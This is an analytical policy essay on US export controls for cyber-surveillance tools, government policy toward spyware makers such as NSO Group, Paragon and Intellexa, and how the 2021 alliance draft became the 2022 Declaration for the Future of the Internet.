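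Critics can point first to how little the code requires. It is voluntary, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023) noted that the subscribing states had not yet settled which goods and technologies it covered. Mark Bromley assessed the code for SIPRI a year after it was published. He noted that EU governments refused 67 applications to export cyber-surveillance tools in 2020 and 2021, so licensing can block sales. But some governments reportedly approved exports to countries that were likely to abuse the tools, partly because they had no common guidelines for judging applications, and the code did not provide any. Bromley proposed that its subscribers write such guidelines, publish a single control list and release data on their licensing decisions. It is unclear whether they have done any of this.

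The code's limited membership is a bigger weakness. The four companies that Commerce listed in November 2021 came from Israel, Russia and Singapore, none of which has joined. Italy and India, which also have surveillance or hacking industries, have not joined either. Bromley warned that producers can move to another country to escape controls. He counted 49 states that had promised, through the code, Wassenaar or the EU, to control these exports. Only five had done so through the code alone: Albania, Costa Rica, Ecuador, Kosovo and North Macedonia. The code's other 20 subscribers already belonged to Wassenaar.

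Supporters can answer that Wassenaar is a poor place to address human rights. Its founders designed it around international security, and its members, who include Russia, decide by consensus. The code lets a smaller group refuse a sale because of abuse by the buyer, even when there is no military risk, and it is open to states outside the older export control groups. Cooperation also makes refusals more effective. Casey (2023), in *Export Controls—International Coordination*, a report for Congress, explains that controls work better when buyers can't get the same product elsewhere, and that coordination protects a country's own exporters from losing sales to foreign rivals.

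On the day the code came out, Commerce published a rule confirming that it could list foreign parties to protect human rights. It also listed eleven entities, including Nicaragua's national police and five Chinese entities. Commerce had already been listing parties on these grounds for years, as Gibson Dunn points out, and needed no international agreement to do so. The timing is therefore weak evidence that Washington was serious about the code, though Mayer Brown's *US and International Partners Publish Code of Conduct for Export Controls* (2023) read it that way. A sale that another subscriber refused because of the code would be better evidence, but no such case appears to be public.

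### US policy on spyware companies since 2023

Biden's executive order of 27 March 2023 covered the US government's own use of commercial spyware and, unlike the export code, was binding. As quoted by three Democratic members of Congress (Lee, Brown and Ansari, 2025), it bars agencies from making operational use of commercial spyware that poses significant security risks to the government or "significant risks of improper use" by foreign governments or people. Agencies may still use spyware that they judge to be free of those risks. Three days later, according to the law firm Thompson Hine, eleven governments issued a separate statement on countering the misuse of spyware. They included Sweden and Switzerland, which had not joined the export code.

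In September 2024, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a $2 million contract with Paragon Solutions, which makes a phone-hacking tool called Graphite. A week after the news broke, the government halted work to check that the contract complied with the order, according to the digital rights group Access Now. The Trump administration lifted the halt in August 2025. By then an American private equity firm had bought Paragon, Michigan Public (2026) reports.

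Quintin, a technologist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, called the change of ownership an "end run around the executive order". American ownership eases the worry that a foreign company could spy on its US customers. But the order also covers misuse by foreign governments, which American ownership does not rule out, and researchers had confirmed that Graphite had been used against journalists and activists in Italy.

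ICE told Congress that it had used Paragon's tools in drug trafficking cases. A procurement notice lists the contract as closed on 20 January 2026, and the Department of Homeland Security said in May that ICE no longer had a relationship with the company, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. In a letter that July, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2026) asked for ICE's records of compliance with the order. It is unclear whether ICE has handed them over.

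In July 2023 the Biden administration added Intellexa, the group behind Predator spyware, to the Entity List, and in 2024 the Treasury sanctioned people and companies connected with it. Treasury sanctions are harsher than an Entity List designation because they freeze assets in the United States and bar Americans from almost all dealings with the target. At the end of 2025 the Treasury lifted the sanctions on three of these people. A US official said they had separated themselves from Intellexa, according to CyberScoop's *Treasury removes Intellexa spyware-linked trio from sanctions list*. Natalia Krapiva of Access Now told The Record that the public deserved to see the evidence.

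US investors bought NSO Group in 2025 and made David Friedman, a former Trump official, its executive chairman. *Critics pan spyware maker NSO’s transparency claims*, a news report from early 2026, describes the company's campaign to leave the Entity List, and there is no sign that it has succeeded. Courts have so far given the targets of Pegasus little help. In September 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed a suit by journalists at El Faro, a Central American news organisation, according to *Court Dismisses Journalists’ Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, which represents the journalists and plans to appeal.

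The listing has not taken Pegasus off the market. *Spyware found on devices belonging to prominent Serbian critics as elections loom* (Otto, 2026) reports that researchers detected it in a campaign against prominent Serbians, including a university rector who backed protests. NSO might have sold more without the listing, but there are no public sales figures to confirm this.

How closely spyware companies work with their customers is also in dispute. Tusk said in December 2026 that NSO had "full access" to what Poland's previous government collected. NSO has long denied having such access to what its customers collect. Amnesty International told Starks that NSO's internal documents show that the company runs the systems that deliver Pegasus and monitors its customers' systems. If Amnesty is right, customers depend on NSO long after the sale, and a government that licensed the export could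 still press the company to cut off an abuser. Amnesty's adviser Elina Castillo Jiménez complained that, without independent audits, governments have to trust the industry's assurances.

In September 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule extending Entity List restrictions to affiliates of certain listed companies, which could have made it harder for spyware firms to trade through related companies. It then suspended the rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027. A White House memorandum of August 2026 is meant to let private businesses spy on or sabotage certain foreign actors, according to Larson's *Trump administration wants to allow companies to hack foreign cybercriminals* (2026). The next month, three lawmakers from both parties urged the Treasury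 to sanction three hack-for-hire groups in India, according to Starks's *Lawmakers call on Treasury to sanction hackers-for-hire* (2026).

It is unclear whether the code is still active. Its subscribers held their first full meeting in the United States on 14–15 September 2023, according to *What The Export Controls Code Means For Emerging Tech* (Burgess and Braverman, 2023). There is little public record of later meetings, but no government seems to have formally withdrawn. International negotiations have continued through the Pall Mall Process, which Britain and France started in 2024. By late October 2026, the process was approaching final talks on guidelines for the use of commercial hacking tools, according to *Apple notifications alert victims in 99 countries about mercenary spyware infections* (Starks, 2026).

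## The Declaration for the Future of the Internet

The administration had also planned to launch an "Alliance for the Future of the Internet" at the December 2021 summit, but postponed it the week of the summit. On 28 April 2022, the United States and 60 partners instead issued a non-binding Declaration for the Future of the Internet.

### The alliance draft

Politico obtained a discussion paper for the alliance in November 2021. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, quoted passages about a group of governments with "reciprocity among members" and "a set of minimum standards". Members would have promised to:

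- adopt high standards for data privacy, data security and cybersecurity;
- use only "trustworthy" suppliers for the core equipment of their networks;
- give one another's software and apps open access, and avoid discriminating against one another in internet regulation, with exceptions for illegal content and national security;
- cooperate on regulating large technology platforms.

According to The Next Web's *What we know about Biden's Alliance for the Future of the Internet* (2021), members were to share a vision statement and then develop a charter of commitments during 2022 and 2023. Companies and NGOs could have signed up to some of these commitments directly.

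The Disruptive Competition Project's *Upcoming Biden Administration Initiative for the Future of the Global Internet* quotes the drafters as writing that some countries had "effectively defected" from the internet's original principles and now treated it as a tool of state power. The drafters named China and Russia, according to Democracy Digest's *'Illustrative Menu of Options' will shape democracy summit*.

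Lapowsky (2021) reported in *What is the Alliance for the Future of the Internet?* that digital rights advocates, foreign governments and other US officials spent the month before the summit pressing the White House to rethink the alliance. Jessica Brandt wrote in the Brookings Institution's *How Biden can make his internet freedom agenda a success* that activists and some US officials feared the alliance would draw scarce resources away from existing groups, deepen distrust among governments that broadly agreed, and weaken the digital rights of people in repressive countries. The White House planned to draft proposals with a few governments before asking civil society for its views.

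Foreign governments' objections are less well documented, but later changes hint at them. According to a Euractiv report republished by CEPA, a Washington think tank, the drafters dropped the word "alliance" because it sounded too military, and removed references to China and Russia.

### How a club could split the internet

The internet consists of many separately run networks that share technical rules and one system of names and addresses. It can split technically if some networks leave the shared system or cut their connections. It can also split politically while the networks remain connected, if governments block services or impose incompatible rules, so that people in different countries find very different things online.

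One sentence in the draft offered members the benefits of an open internet "while declining those benefits to non-adherent nations". The Internet Governance Project asked whether this meant disconnecting those countries or excluding them from the domain name system, the directory computers use to find websites. The sentence could also be read more mildly, because several of the promises to members concerned trade and regulation, and a country can be denied favourable rules and still stay connected.

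Even the milder version could divide countries. Suppose a developing country's main phone company relies on equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Ruth Berry, the NSC's director for digital technology policy, called Huawei "untrustworthy" in January 2022, according to the Internet Governance Project. The country might have to replace the equipment at great expense or stay out of the alliance. If it stayed out, members could favour one another's software firms over that country's, and it would have more reason to adopt Chinese services and rules.

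If democracies withheld an open internet from people whose government already blocks foreign news, they could also hurt that government's opponents far more than the government itself. Brandt argued that any framework should protect people's digital rights in every country. She also thought that calling for a "new" vision of the internet would help Russia and China, which were asking for new rules.

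Officials replied that authoritarian governments had started the split and that the United States and its allies wanted to save the internet "from splintering", as one put it in the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on the Declaration* (2022). Russia's blocking of websites supports the claim that authoritarian governments started the split. But officials didn't explain in their reply how shutting out more countries would have helped, and by then the administration had dropped the idea.

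### Tim Wu's consultation

Tim Wu, a Columbia law professor known for his work on net neutrality, was Biden's adviser on technology and competition. On 9 December 2021, the summit's first day, he took the plan to the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting held that year in Poland. According to the White House transcript, officials described the summit's technology work to reporters that day without mentioning the alliance.

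Wu said he wanted no new institution or treaty, but he expected governments to commit themselves "in harder terms than they have before", according to the Internet Governance Forum's *A Conversation on the Future of the Internet* (2021). He wanted the alliance to have "some teeth" and thought governments should be nervous about breaking its rules. When participants asked who would enforce the rules, he said any enforcement mechanisms would lie outside the alliance but did not say where.

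Yik Chan Chin, a professor in Beijing, asked whether the alliance was aimed at China. Wu said any country that accepted the principles could join. The moderator, Rebecca MacKinnon of the Wikimedia Foundation, pointed out that international human rights law includes a right to take part in politics. Wu answered that the drafters had not yet decided which human rights texts they meant.

The Internet Governance Project thought Wu's answer on China was his worst mistake. It wanted an open contrast between liberal and Chinese ideas of the internet, but without a campaign against Chinese companies. The leaked draft had combined the contrast with such a campaign. Separating them was probably Wu's hardest diplomatic problem, because governments that shared American values might still buy from Huawei.

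### What changed by April

The final text, *A Declaration for the Future of the Internet*, differs from the leaked draft mainly in what governments had to do to join.

| | Alliance draft, 2021 | Declaration, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Governments that meet minimum standards | Any government that endorses the principles |
| Obligations | Reciprocity, minimum standards and a later charter | Principles that are "not legally binding" |
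| Outsiders | No benefits for "non-adherent nations" | No exclusion, and an open invitation to join |
| Tone | China and Russia named; talk of defection | "Some authoritarian governments", none named |

The Internet Governance Project welcomed the changes, which made the initiative weaker but less divisive. It overstated them by saying that all language aimed at Chinese equipment suppliers had been removed. Signatories still promised to use "trustworthy" suppliers and to judge them partly on "non-technical factors", which could include a company's ties to its government. But each country could now make that judgement for itself.

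The White House list of 60 partners included all 27 EU members, the European Commission, Japan, Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan. Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico and South Africa did not join. Neither did Chile or Norway, although Norway had helped found the export initiative four months earlier. The Brookings Institution's *Battle lines for the future of the internet* puts the combined population of five missing countries (Brazil, India, Indonesia, the Philippines and Turkey) at more than two billion. South Korea was between governments at the launch and joined in May.

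### Five groups of principles, and five tests

On human rights, governments promised not to use the internet or algorithms for unlawful surveillance and repression, including "social score cards" and arrests for predicted crimes. The Electronic Frontier Foundation called the principles "laudable" but listed malware and mass surveillance among the practices that many signatories would have to change. The Polish government that signed the declaration used Pegasus spyware, which later led to criminal charges. Access Now complained in *Empty promises?* that the text largely avoids the subject of mass surveillance, which the United States and its closest intelligence partners had pioneered.

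To protect the free flow of information, signatories agreed not to shut down the internet or block "lawful content". The word "lawful" allows a government to make content illegal and then block it. The declaration narrows this loophole by referring to international human rights law, but it doesn't assign anyone to check whether national laws comply.

*International Coalition Launches Declaration for the Future of the Internet* (Hendrix, 2022) reports that the British minister Nadine Dorries used her speech at the launch to promote the Online Safety Bill, which would make platforms answerable for harmful content. EFF's list of troubling practices included pressure on platforms to police speech, and the internet policy specialist Konstantinos Komaitis thought the bill should have kept Britain out of the declaration. The bill's supporters would answer that the declaration also commits governments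 to protecting children online, so both sides could cite it.

EFF also criticised signatories for failing to build affordable high-speed networks. Wu pointed to $65 billion for broadband in the United States. Free Press, an American advocacy group, still wanted the government to make broadband "affordable and available to everyone". Construction spending is a poor measure of the promise of affordable access, because new cables don't help a household that can't pay the monthly bill.

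The declaration covers cybercrime, election interference, fair markets and the protection of personal data. In *White House Announces "Declaration for the Future of the Internet"* (2022), the privacy group EPIC used the declaration to press the United States for surveillance reform, comprehensive privacy protections and an independent data protection agency. The Brookings Institution noted that the United States was the only large, advanced democracy among the signatories without a comprehensive privacy law. In October 2022, Biden signed an order that added safeguards to US intelligence gathering, but it did not regulate what companies collect.

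**Multistakeholder governance** means that governments, companies, engineers and civil society run the internet together. China and Russia had set out a rival position on 4 February 2022, defending each state's right to regulate its "national segments" of the internet and seeking a larger role for the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency run by governments.

The United States applied this principle badly when it drafted the declaration. Access Now's lawyer Peter Micek said the text was "born out of a black box". At the UN forum in November 2022, Wolfgang Kleinwächter, a veteran of internet governance, gave it an A+ for substance and a B- for procedure. Wu answered that the drafters had held several sessions with outside groups. According to the Internet Governance Forum's *Declaration for the Future of the Internet* (2022), Pearse O'Donohue of the European Commission admitted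 that the process had been imperfect but thought a longer, open negotiation would have weakened the text.

### The case for a text without legal force

Wu and Peter Harrell, the NSC's senior director for international economics, defended the declaration in the Brookings Institution's *The Democratic Future of the Internet* (2022). Wu said that governments break any law or set of principles at some point, but that a shared text gives everyone a "reference point" for what they should and should not do. He added at the UN forum that autumn that engineers and network operators had long followed their own norms, while governments had few norms for how they treated the internet.

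Harrell hoped that civil society would hold signatories to account, which MacKinnon had already promised to do. O'Donohue argued that signing exposes a government to public criticism, which is useful even with countries whose records are still poor.

Anriette Esterhuysen of the Association for Progressive Communications, an international network that promotes internet access and rights, said that a few governments can write a text and ask others to express general agreement, but countries expected to comply need to feel that the text is theirs. She also warned against dividing the world into governments that were "with us" and those that were not. Marietje Schaake of Stanford, a former member of the European Parliament, was more favourable, but feared that governments would sign principles instead of regulating at home.

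The defenders' argument is strongest for internet shutdowns, because outsiders can detect one within hours and a signatory that orders one has clearly broken its commitment. The argument is weaker for promises such as "fair online markets" or "trustworthy" suppliers, where a government can usually claim to have complied. Groups such as Freedom House were already tracking online freedom before the declaration, so it mainly gave them signed commitments to cite when criticizing governments.

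### Kalathil's part

Much of the declaration dates from Kalathil's time in office, though she left about two months before its launch. Politico published the draft while she was overseeing preparations for the summit where the alliance was to appear. Wu's list of prohibitions that December already included shutdowns, social scoring, arrests for predicted crimes and interference in elections, all of which are in the final text.

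No public document connects her by name with the alliance or the declaration. Her biographies at the USC Annenberg Center on Communication Leadership and Policy, the German Marshall Fund and the Wilson Center credit her with the summit and the anti-corruption strategy, "among other initiatives". That phrase could cover the alliance, but if she had led work on a declaration with 60 partners, at least one of the biographies would probably have named it.

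The officials whom sources do name worked in other offices. At a Brookings Institution event, the moderator introduced Wu and Harrell as "two of the lead White House architects of the declaration". Wu worked at the National Economic Council, which is separate from the NSC. Berry, who spoke for the project in January 2022, worked in Harrell's economics directorate at the NSC.

The evidence supports only limited inferences about Kalathil's role. She must have known about a major launch planned for her summit, and her team may well have commented on the draft. Reports on the dispute don't name the US officials who objected to it, so she could even have been one of them.

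### After the launch

Governments and outside groups met in Prague on 2 November 2022 for a conference with workshops on the declaration's principles. According to the European Commission, Jake Sullivan announced there that American and European experts would explore joint research on sharing data and AI models securely. At the UN forum later that month, O'Donohue said the declaration had nearly 70 partners, while Wu said it had close to 65. One participant complained that there was still no plan of action. Kleinwächter suggested letting companies and civil society sign as well. Wu replied that the declaration was intended for governments because they were shutting down networks and spying on people.

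It is unclear whether the signatories still meet as a group. The White House launch announcement is now on an archived site. The United States has left the Freedom Online Coalition but does not seem to have withdrawn from the declaration. It has little need to withdraw, because the declaration has no secretariat or membership fee.

The principle of multistakeholder governance has had more success at the UN, where a review that ended in December 2025 gave the Internet Governance Forum a permanent mandate and called for stable funding and staff. The forum's supporters had campaigned for this for years, and there is no evidence that the declaration influenced the result.
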